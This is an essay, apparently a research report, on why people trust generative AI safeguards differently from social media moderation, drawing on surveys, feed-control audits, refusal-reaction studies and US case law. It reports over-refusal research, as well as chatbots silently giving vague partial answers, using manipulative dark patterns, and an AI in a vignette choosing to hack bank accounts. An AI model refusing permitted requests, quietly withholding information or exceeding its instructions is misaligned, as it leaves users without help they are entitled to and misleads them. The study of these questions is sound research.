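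Other answers in the Reuters Institute's survey also suggest that people don't generally want tighter rules on something just because it is new. More people wanted users to prove their identity on social media (69%) than on generative AI (61%). The share who wanted platforms to offer only strong privacy settings was similar for every kind of platform, from 43% for search engines to 48% for generative AI.

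People may instead turn to governments when a technology's rules are unsettled, whether or not they use the technology themselves. By 2024 Facebook had been publishing rules for its users for well over a decade, while few people could have described an AI company's content policy. If so, another year of using ChatGPT would do little to change whom people want in charge, but knowing the rules and seeing them work might.

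## Control over the system and awareness of its moderation

People's sense of control may explain more of the difference in trust between social media and AI than novelty does. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones they don't, such as electricity generation. Slovic and other psychologists later argued that familiarity and control over the outcome also seemed to affect how much risk people would accept.

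Control over a feed or a chatbot may mean choosing whether to be exposed to something, steering what it provides, or contesting a decision. Someone can have one of these without the others, such as when they can choose whether to open a feed but can't steer what it shows.

### Choosing, steering and contesting

A chatbot mostly produces what its user asks for, while a feed shows posts the user didn't request. A teenager who opens Instagram to look at a friend's holiday photos may come across a post about self-harm. With ChatGPT, she would normally have to bring it up herself. If choosing what they see makes people more trusting, they should trust chatbots more than feeds, contrary to the common claim. Most survey results on trust fit this prediction fairly well.

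However, people do not always freely choose to use generative AI. Some need chatbots for work, and others come across AI summaries in their search results. People also do not choose to see the fake images that others make with AI and post online.

Users can also steer a chatbot more easily than a social media feed. A user who dislikes an answer can reword the question and see the effect at once. A feed responds to follows, likes and viewing time, but the user can rarely tell which of these led to a particular post. In a 2018 Pew survey, only 14% of Facebook users thought ordinary users had a lot of control over what appeared in their News Feed. Chatbot users have the least control over safeguards, though, because developers train models to keep to their limits when a user argues. Facebook users likewise can't change Meta's rules on what it removes.

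Social media users are better able to contest moderation than generative AI users, at least in principle. They can appeal when Meta removes a post, but people whose requests ChatGPT refuses can usually only complain or try again.

| Kind of control | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing exposure | Users open the app but don't request most posts | Users usually raise the subject |
| Steering | Buttons, follows and viewing habits, with uncertain effects | Rewording and follow-up questions, with immediate effects |
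| Contesting | Formal appeals against removals, but users seldom notice demotions | Usually no formal appeal against a refusal |

If a lack of control makes people distrust AI safeguards in particular, the most likely reason is that they can't appeal decisions. There is a little evidence that appeals matter. Unitary's *Human vs. Machine*, a summary of research by a company that sells moderation software, describes a study in which people who approved of moderation by algorithm often did so on conditions, such as being able to appeal to a human. But whether people saw a decision as legitimate depended most on whether they agreed with it, so a right of appeal may do little for trust if appeals usually fail.

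### Tests of feed controls

Most large platforms have buttons for rejecting unwanted posts or videos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran the largest independent test of them. Its report, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), studied YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons or, for a control group, sent YouTube nothing. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

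Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. In an accompanying survey, 39.3% of people felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. People who volunteer to investigate YouTube may be more critical of it than most users, but the experiment suggests their frustration had some basis. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported.

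A second test from the same year gave a very different result for "Not interested". In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 139 simulated accounts. Each watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as right-wing politics or opposition to religion, and then repeated a single tactic 40 times to get rid of recommendations on that subject. "Not interested" reduced the subject's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average. In the accounts that had watched videos opposing religion, the share fell from 42% to 2%. No tactic had a reliable effect on YouTube's recommendations beside a video.

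Both results can be right. The simulated accounts rejected every video on the subject that they could and watched no more of them. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as usual, and some may have watched videos like those they had rejected, which would have made YouTube more likely to recommend more of them. The button may therefore work for someone who uses it persistently but not for someone who clicks it once. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the button existed.

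These two results may not apply to feeds in 2026. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of what influences TikTok's recommendations and found that the results had changed significantly in three years. Small differences in how the simulated users behaved could also change the results.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested ways to avoid unwanted videos on TikTok's mobile app. They trained accounts on videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts. Some copies skipped every video on the subject, while others watched such videos and marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the number of unwanted videos, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. But TikTok puts that button in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, where people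 may not find it.

In the last stage, some of the accounts stopped rejecting the subject and began to watch it again. Many soon had feeds full of it, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. This suits someone who has regained an interest in cooking, but for someone trying to give up gambling or avoid diet videos, a few weak moments could undo a deliberate choice. It is hard to distinguish these people by what they watch, so steering the feed by behaviour gives the least control to those who need it most.

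### Newer controls and legal rights

Platforms have since added more direct controls. In 2025 TikTok promoted a "Manage Topics" page, where users can move sliders to see more or less of a subject. That December, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the subjects its software has inferred a user likes and lets the user change them. These settings address part of Mozilla's criticism, because a user can act before an unwanted video appears. Kaplan and colleagues tested the "Not Interested" button, so their results don't show how well the topic settings work.

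The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made this option too hard to use, partly because Facebook and Instagram went back to the personalised feed when people reopened the apps. The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice, and Meta said it would appeal. Even a lasting choice gives users control only over personalisation, and Meta's rules on what it removes still apply.

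The same Act strengthens users' ability to contest decisions. A platform that removes or demotes a user's post must normally tell the user why. The user can complain to the company, which must not rely on software alone to decide complaints, and can then take the dispute to an independent body. These rights concern content that users have provided, so they don't clearly help a person whose chatbot has declined to write something.

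AI companies offer an equivalent of an appeal in a few cases. An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager can prove their age and get the adult version of ChatGPT back. But a novelist who thinks ChatGPT was wrong to refuse a scene can only rate the reply, rephrase the request or use a different model. Switching models is a form of control, and for some people a stronger one than any appeal, because it doesn't mean leaving friends behind, as leaving a social network can.

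### A say in the rules

Users could also have some influence over the moderation rules. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, tested whether this would make people more trusting. They showed 676 people a system that classified posts as harmful or harmless, using posts that contained suicidal thoughts or hate speech. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 18 versions, which differed in whether AI, a human or both had classified the post, whether the system had flagged it, and how much participants could see or do. In the most open versions, people could add their own terms to the list of words the system used.

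People who could add words trusted the AI as much as they trusted a human editor. Molina and Sundar concluded that giving feedback raised trust by making people feel they had more influence. Their study is better evidence on control than most surveys because they randomly assigned who could add words, and it concerns trust in moderation itself.

The participants had only one session with an unfamiliar system, though, so they had no time to find out whether their words made any difference. A company could produce the same feeling by collecting suggestions and ignoring them. Mozilla's volunteers had used YouTube for years, and many had concluded that its buttons did nothing. People who discover that a control is useless could end up trusting the system less than if it had offered them no control.

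A similar arrangement for a chatbot might let adults decide how graphic the violence in a story can be. Developers could not sensibly extend it to instructions for making weapons, so people would influence the limits that matter least for safety. Users may also run into these limits most often.

### Moderation that users don't notice

People might object more to AI safeguards simply because they notice them more. Suppose a feed wrongly hides 20 of every 1,000 posts a person would have wanted to see, and a chatbot wrongly refuses 2 of every 1,000 harmless requests. The person notices none of the feed's mistakes and both of the chatbot's, so they may think the chatbot is more heavy-handed, although its error rate is a tenth of the feed's.

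This explanation requires people to be unaware of what feeds hide, and many once were. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Of these, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered their News Feed. They thought they had missed friends' posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Some had drawn painful conclusions about their friendships, like the one quoted in the title.

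The researchers built a tool that displayed everything a participant's friends had posted beside the smaller selection that Facebook had shown. Many participants were surprised, and some were angry, especially when posts from close friends or family were missing. One compared the experience to "waking up in 'the Matrix'". Their anger often faded as they looked through the hidden posts, many of which were birthday messages and conversations between other people. When participants could rearrange a sample of shown and hidden posts, they moved only 17% of them on average. By the end, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate Facebook's filter.

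Two to six months later, 30 participants answered follow-up questions. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before. Six were less satisfied, and one had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. Twenty-one of the 30 had begun trying to influence the feed, for instance by changing settings or being more careful about what they liked. Eslami and colleagues found that knowing about the filter generally made people feel more in control.

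These results support only part of the visibility explanation. People reacted badly when they discovered the filter, but for most of them the reaction didn't last. The study also let them inspect what Facebook had hidden and discuss it with a researcher, opportunities that someone refused by a chatbot doesn't have. The study was small, and it examined how Facebook ordinarily selects friends' posts, not how it demotes posts that might break a rule.

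Far more people now know that software chooses what they see, but this general knowledge doesn't help them tell when a particular post has been demoted. In a 2022 survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, nearly one in ten social media users believed that a platform had secretly limited the reach of their posts. Some were probably right, and others may have written posts that few people wanted to read. Secrecy makes it hard for users to tell which happened, so it may encourage suspicion. That would help explain why most Americans suspect social media sites of political censorship.

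Reddit is a partial exception, because its moderators often post a public comment telling a user why they removed something. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, traced what users did after 11.8 million such notices between 2021 and 2025. Most users did not have another post removed. But some posted much less afterwards, most often after a notice from an account shared by a team of moderators and least often after one from a bot. The comparison is not an experiment, and bots may deal with simpler violations.

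The wording mattered too. A fuller explanation was associated with less repeat rule-breaking after routine violations, but could be associated with more after serious ones. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 had effects that remained after they corrected for the number of tests. They measured behaviour rather than trust, and had no comparison group of users whose posts were removed without notice. Still, their results suggest that visible moderation need not drive people away, and that its effect depends on how moderators present it.

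### Reactions to refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how people react to visible limits on a chatbot. In the study, 480 Americans each judged eight replies, giving 3,840 sets of ratings. Participants chose subjects that interested them and received a question to put to the chatbot, along with a motive for asking it. For example, some were to imagine asking "How do vaccines work?" as a medical student, and others as someone writing a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful.

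The researchers had prepared five types of reply to each question. A full answer gave the user everything they had asked for. A flat refusal declined without a reason, and an explained refusal gave one. A redirection declined but offered related information. A partial answer discussed the subject in general terms, left out anything specific enough to act on, and did not mention that anything was missing. Every participant saw all five types and rated each reply from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the reported effects:

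| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 5.34 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

People rated flat refusals lowest on every measure. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and a partial answer by 1.41. Giving a reason for a refusal helped a little, mainly by making the refusal seem more appropriate and open.

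Overall, the user's motive explained little of the variation in ratings, between 0% and about 2%. How well the reply matched expectations explained far more, including 73% of the variation in satisfaction. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction immediately after the same reply, and someone annoyed by it would probably rate both lower.

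Motive had a small effect overall, but it affected satisfaction with flat refusals and full answers in opposite directions. Based on the averages implied by the study's regression results, people with a harmful motive were more satisfied with flat refusals than people with a harmless motive (2.4 versus 1.7) and less satisfied with full answers (5.4 versus 5.7). Both groups averaged 4.1 for partial answers. People seem to have been somewhat more forgiving of a refusal when they knew their motive was harmful.

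Zheng and colleagues interpret the same regression differently, as evidence that people with harmful motives reacted worse to being refused. But in their design, the motive and the type of reply together determine whether the chatbot was right to refuse. A regression that includes all three can't separate their effects, so its individual terms are unreliable. The averages implied by the regression avoid this problem, and they suggest that people with harmful motives reacted less badly to flat refusals.

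The good ratings for partial answers fit the visibility explanation. These replies withheld the same kind of detail as a refusal would have, but participants had no statement to object to. Participants rated partial answers as slightly more transparent than explained refusals (4.41 against 4.25), although the chatbot said it was withholding information only in the explained refusals. Visibility can't fully explain the ratings, because partial answers also contained more useful information than flat refusals.

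The study measured reactions to single, pre-written replies, not general trust in AI safeguards. The questions put to the chatbot also looked harmless. Almost anyone would resent a chatbot that refused to explain vaccines, so the results are better evidence about over-refusal than about reactions to a chatbot refusing to help build a bomb.

Developers have not consistently followed these preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, none newer than 2025, and found that they gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. When Li and colleagues sent newer models openly harmful requests, only 4% of the replies were partial answers. Of the refusals, 90% said no explicitly, though 39% also offered some safer help. Refusals have also become less polite. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 4% or fewer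 for those from early 2026. Li and colleagues did not test how users felt about this change.

Irritation with refusals is unlikely to have caused the 2024 gap over who should set content policies, because many respondents had probably never had a chatbot refuse a request. Such irritation could matter more now that more people use chatbots.

Partial answers may offer developers a way to reduce complaints without loosening any rule. They also carry the risk that Eslami and colleagues observed when Facebook users learned what their feeds had left out. A user who later finds that a chatbot gave them a deliberately vague answer may feel deceived and start to doubt its complete answers too. Developers could avoid this by saying what is missing, but the partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' study included no such note, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain with one.

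## Who is seen as responsible for harmful content and for moderating it

When an Instagram post encourages self-harm, a user wrote it and Meta failed to stop it, but when a chatbot does, the words come from the company's own product. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who role-play with Character.AI's chatbots, describes it as a core challenge that AI companies are responsible for creating risky content, whereas traditional platforms are responsible for hosting it. People who see the two failures this way could distrust AI companies more than social media companies, even if both let through the same amount of harmful content.

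### Causing harm and allowing it

People tend to judge causing harm more severely than allowing it, even when the intention and the result are the same. Psychologists call this omission bias. In a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, participants read about a tennis player who hopes his opponent will eat a dish the opponent is allergic to before their match. In one version the player recommends the dish, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it. Many participants thought recommending it was worse.

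Some philosophers argue that this isn't a bias, because people have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to prevent it. Either way, the tendency should make people angrier at OpenAI for a harmful answer than at Meta for leaving up a post with the same words.

Omission bias should also affect how people see overcautious moderation. On a feed, removing a harmless post is an act and leaving a harmful one up is an omission. With a chatbot, giving a harmful answer is an act and refusing a harmless request is an omission. People should therefore be more forgiving of a feed that is too lenient and of a chatbot that is too strict. The strong support for AI safety measures in the US and Germany fits this prediction, but participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated flat refusals poorly, which does not fit. They were imagining that they wanted the answer, and people may mind an omission more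 when it affects them.

The line between causing and allowing harm is also less clear than the Instagram example suggests. A recommender system may show a post to someone who never asked for it, which is more than leaving the post up. A chatbot may produce harmful content after a user has spent an hour trying to get around its safeguards. The public also doesn't fully excuse platforms for what their users write, as responses to the Reuters Institute's question about false information showed.

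### Blaming the user, the model or the company

How much people blame an AI system depends heavily on what its user asked for. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Three groups of 52 to 56 people each read a different version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI were each to blame and how much each had caused the losses.

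| What happened | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Cause: user | Cause: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Participants blamed whoever had chosen the hacking. Blame barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well, and participants still gave the user a blame score of nearly 50.

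Applied to chatbots, these results suggest that people would mostly blame a user who asks for bomb-making instructions and gets them. They would blame the AI more if a user asked for comfort and it encouraged self-harm. A company might therefore lose less trust when someone deliberately defeats its safeguards than when the safeguards fail an unsuspecting user. However, hacking a bank is a much more independent act than answering a question, and participants rated the AI, not the company behind it.

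In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer a major cause of the harm. This reduced how much of the harm they attributed to the user, but not how much they attributed to the AI. So people may hold a company responsible without excusing its model.

In a further experiment, the human and the AI swapped roles. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing. If people simply judged AI more harshly than humans, they should have seen the AI as more of a cause. Other research also points to leniency towards AI. *For Me or Against Me?* cites findings that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, and its own participants saw unfavourable decisions as fairer when they came from AI than from a person.

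People may blame AI more when it seems to have a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found this in three studies of moral wrongdoing involving AI, and warned that companies could use an AI as a scapegoat. A chatbot that apologises and remembers a user's problems gives people more reason to imagine a mind than a social media feed does. If people then direct their anger at the model, the company that made it could escape some of that anger and might not lose their trust.

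People disagree about whom to blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people react to dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) in chatbots' replies. When a chatbot claimed a false authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it hid its reasoning, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people see some failures as the company's design and others as the model's own behaviour.

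Participants in that study blamed users less readily than those in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), who criticised the human in every scenario, often for not understanding the AI's limits or for continuing to argue with it. More experienced users frequently blamed poor prompting, and others blamed the programmer. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. A survey that offers "the AI company" as a single answer may therefore combine several judgements.

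Few experiments have varied the source of the same harmful content, though *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* comes close. Participants in four countries read about Robin, who had published a blog post full of harmful disinformation. Some read that Robin had used a standard language model, and others that Robin had used one personalised to Robin's own writing. In every country except Singapore, a control group read a version without either model. In the UK, how Robin had produced the post explained about 10% of the variation in how much participants blamed Robin. It had a slight effect in China and no reliable effect in the US.

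Robin is a human author in every version of that story, so the experiment can't show how people would divide blame between a platform and an AI company. Its results do suggest that AI involvement doesn't change people's moral judgements in the same way everywhere.

### Who should deal with AI's failures

People may blame one party for a harm and expect another to prevent it. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the US in August 2025. Each person considered one situation involving an invented chatbot called Waso, such as Waso suggesting a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with an allergy. Participants then wrote, in their own words, who should address the potential harms of generative AI. The researchers grouped the answers, and one answer could belong to several groups.

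| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| People who use AI | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

The difference between governments and companies is too small to mean much. Almost 30% of participants thought several parties should share the work. Many thought companies were best placed to fix the problems because, as one participant put it, "They built it", but wanted regulators to make sure the companies fixed them. This may be why so many people in the Reuters Institute's survey wanted governments to set content policies for generative AI, since people can object to a company writing its own rules because they think it is responsible for its product.

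By contrast, in an earlier survey cited by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, American adults generally assigned much more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. The open-ended question may explain some of the difference, since participants who did not mention users might still have assigned them considerable responsibility if asked to rate each party.

The sample was also unusual. About 93% of participants already used generative AI, and most of those users described themselves as proficient. They readily noticed errors visible in an answer, such as invented facts, but seldom mentioned problems with earlier steps, such as how a company collects its training data. People who don't connect a bad answer to the decisions behind it may underestimate the company's responsibility.

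The survey had no matching question about social media, so it doesn't show whether people would give Meta less responsibility than OpenAI for a similar harm.

### Authors and hosts in American law

American law also separates authors from hosts. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook post defames someone, that person can sue the author but usually not Meta. The same law protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

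Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helps to create, because the law counts anyone even partly responsible for developing information as one of its providers. A company could argue that a chatbot's reply comes from the user's prompt or the training data, but that is harder than attributing a post to the person who wrote it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover content generated by AI.

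The Court's reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that year resembled omission bias. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by failing to keep it off their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the claim relied so heavily on the companies' failure to act.

Companies have a different defence if their moderation counts as their own speech, because the First Amendment then limits how far the government can regulate it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms could moderate. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority described choosing and ordering posts under a platform's own rules as protected expression. Brown (2026) notes in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that the Court did not decide whether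 this protection also covers recommender systems.

Section 230 protects platforms from liability only for other people's speech, so a platform that claims its feed as its own speech may weaken that protection. A federal appeals court followed this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge to her. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Other appeals courts have taken the opposite view, leaving it unsettled whether a platform that recommends posts is only hosting them.

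AI companies could use the free speech defence too. Brown writes that if a platform expresses itself by banning certain posts, an AI company arguably does the same by preventing its chatbot from producing certain content. But American courts have generally protected conduct as expression only if it is meant to convey a message that an audience would recognise. Brown points out that a user may see no message in a safeguard that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual.

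Chatbot users may have rights of their own, because American and European law also protect people's freedom to receive information. Some legal scholars argue that a government could violate this freedom by forbidding chatbots to discuss subjects such as abortion or climate change. This argument concerns government limits, so it would not give users a right to an answer from OpenAI when ChatGPT refuses a request.

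A Florida court considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in a lawsuit against Character.AI. The plaintiff was the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died after forming an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, partly because users had a right to receive them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and she allowed claims that the app was a defective product to proceed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question open for higher courts.

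Plaintiffs have used similar reasoning against feeds. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps were addictive and had harmed her mental health. Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling rather than on particular posts, which let them avoid much of the protection that Section 230 gives to hosts. In the same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children. Both claims concerned Meta's own conduct, not its users' posts.

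Meta and YouTube disputed the Los Angeles verdict, and a jury's decision does not bind other courts. Still, lawyers now argue in similar terms that social media and AI companies designed something dangerous. If the public comes to see feeds this way, the authorship explanation will predict a smaller gap in trust.

### Human and AI moderators

People's views of moderation may also depend on who does the moderating. If they distrust decisions made by AI, they might distrust a chatbot's safeguards for that reason alone. The experiments on feeds give mixed results.

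*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) found little sign of such distrust. The study surveyed 2,870 people in the US, the Netherlands and Portugal in April 2020. Each participant saw an offensive post containing either profanity or hate speech, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a member of the platform's staff, named John in the American version, or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either gave no specific reason, linked to the platform's rules, or said exactly what was wrong with the post.

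Participants rated the human and the algorithm about equally for fairness, legitimacy and trust. The main difference was in transparency, where they rated the algorithm higher (4.90 out of 7) than the human (4.66) when the notice gave no specific reason. The difference disappeared when the notice gave a specific explanation. Facebook funded the research, though the researchers said the company had no part in the design or reporting.

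When the algorithm's removal notice directed people to the platform's general rules, they considered the removal less fair and trusted the algorithm less than when the notice gave no reason. This did not happen with the human moderator. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that people expect a personal response from an algorithm, so a link to general rules disappoints them.

Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, found that people distrusted AI moderators more, but only in some circumstances. According to Newswise, the researchers invited nearly 400 people to test what they said was a new social network for sharing pictures of food. Over two days, participants saw a comment that a moderator had dealt with. The researchers randomly varied whether the comment was clearly harassment or ambiguous, and whether the moderator was identified as AI, as other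 users or not at all.

When the harassment was clear, people trusted all three kinds of moderator about equally. When it was ambiguous, they trusted the AI's decision less and saw the system as less accountable. The type of moderator did not affect how fair or objective they thought the moderation was.

Ambiguity may explain why the two studies differ. Gonçalves and colleagues chose plainly offensive posts, so participants could see that the moderator's decision was reasonable. Ozanne and colleagues used ambiguous comments, so participants were less able to check the decision. However, hate speech usually takes more judgement to identify than profanity, and Gonçalves and colleagues found no greater preference for human moderators on hate speech.

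### Experts, juries and company bosses

AI did worse when people compared it with experts. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2023 in which 3,000 Americans each rated 20 possible decision-makers on whether they should judge if a post is harmfully misleading. Because people tend to accept any process that gives them the answer they want, the researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with each decision.

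Participants answered five questions about each decision-maker, such as whether it could be trusted and whether it should have the authority to decide. The table gives the average legitimacy scores on a scale from 1 to 7. The expert panels and the panels of ordinary people each had three members, who did not discuss the case. The ordinary people needed no qualifications.

| Decision-maker | Legitimacy |
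|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced panel of ordinary people | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative panel of ordinary people | 3.4 |
| Users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

People considered the head of the company no more legitimate than a coin flip, and an algorithm only slightly more legitimate. They may therefore want a company to pay for moderation and take responsibility for its mistakes without wanting its chief executive to judge their posts.

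A panel's make-up could matter as much as its members' professional standing. A representative panel of 30 ordinary people who had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed each case scored 4.2, the same as the subject experts. Increasing the panel to 3,000 people brought no further benefit. Republicans rated the best panels of ordinary people above the best panels of experts, while Democrats preferred the experts.

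*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar preference for experts in a much smaller experiment. The 93 participants, all American Facebook users, saw decisions supposedly made by paid contractors, algorithms, panels of experts and juries of users. On a scale with a range of 20 points, experts scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Their 1.0-point lead over contractors was not statistically significant.

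Participants' comments showed that they could see an algorithm as impartial without trusting it. Just over half named the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but only 30% named it the most trustworthy, and 34% named it the least trustworthy. Those who found it least trustworthy often said it lacked human understanding or performed poorly.

People sometimes see a company's moderation decisions as fairer than those made by other users. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) describes an experiment with 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter. Participants thought punishing the author of an illegal post was fairer on a platform with company moderators than on one with volunteers. People may see punishment for illegal behaviour as a job for an institution, even if they would let volunteers settle smaller disputes.

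### Agreement with the outcome

Whether people agree with a decision seems to matter more than who made it. Pan and colleagues randomly varied whether each moderator removed a post or left it up, and asked participants what they thought should have happened. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised a moderator's legitimacy rating by about 7.4 points, four times the gap in ratings between experts and algorithms. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in ratings.

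The researchers had chosen posts about which people strongly disagreed, including posts on vaccines, race and electoral fraud, so agreement could matter more than it would have with spam or an obvious threat. But Gonçalves and colleagues used posts that most people would find offensive, and the content still mattered more than the moderator. On their seven-point scale, people rated removing hate speech almost a full point fairer than removing profanity. Their ratings were almost the same whether a human or an algorithm had removed the post.

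*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* extends the finding beyond Europe and the US. In a survey experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, whether users agreed with the outcome had the most consistent effect on how legitimate they considered the decision. It mattered little whether the decision came from an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society group.

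A right to contest a decision also had little effect on its own, but it mattered in combination with whether users agreed with the decision. Algorithmic decisions seemed most legitimate when users agreed with them and could contest them, and far less legitimate when users could contest them but disagreed. Offering an appeal may draw attention to a decision that people already think is wrong, so AI companies shouldn't assume an appeals process would make refusals more acceptable.

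It can be unclear who is responsible for moderation. *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, an Oxford thesis on TikTok in South and Southeast Asia, describes governments turning moderation into a political issue while TikTok presents it as non-political. According to the thesis, this creates "accountability vacuums". Users who dislike a removal may not know whether to blame the company or a government that pressured it.

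Who moderates still matters in some cases. Martel and colleagues found large differences between decision-makers partly because they told all participants to assume they disagreed with the decision, which removed the strongest influence on ratings. In Ozanne and colleagues' experiment, people trusted AI less when they could not easily tell whether the decision was right. People may rely on who decided when the outcome gives them little guidance. Pan and colleagues' data do not clearly support this, because participants preferred experts by about the same amount whether or not they agreed with the decision. But with only 93 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

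### From feeds to chatbots

Software makes most of the moderation decisions on a large social media feed, so these experiments don't show that people distrust generative AI safeguards because AI applies them. Anyone who objects to AI moderation in general has reason to distrust both, and that objection would create a gap in trust only if people knew about the AI in one and not in the other. Many people may picture human moderators when they think of Facebook. If so, telling them how much moderation is automated could lower their trust in feeds without changing their view of chatbots.

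The AI moderators in these experiments also had a simpler role than a chatbot, because they judged posts that other people had written. A chatbot both produces content and declines to produce it, so a person may doubt its safeguards because they doubt its facts, dislike its manner or think the company built it carelessly. None of these concerns applies to ModerHate, whose only job was to remove posts.

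Most participants in the experiments were also bystanders, whereas people refused by a chatbot wanted the answer. This difference could produce a large gap in perceived legitimacy even if people trusted both kinds of moderation equally. In Pan and colleagues' results, each additional point of agreement with a decision, on a five-point scale, was associated with a legitimacy score 1.87 points higher. If people who read about a removed post averaged 4 for agreement and people refused by a chatbot averaged 2, the refusals would score 3.7 points lower (2 × 1.87) from agreement alone, about twice the gap between experts and algorithms. These agreement scores are invented, and the effect for chatbots might be larger or smaller.

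The experiments are also weak evidence of how people would react to harmful content that moderation misses. They mostly concern decisions to remove or label posts, while the authorship explanation is about whom people blame when moderation fails. In Gonçalves and colleagues' study, the algorithm made no mistakes for participants to judge, and participants gave their ratings more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

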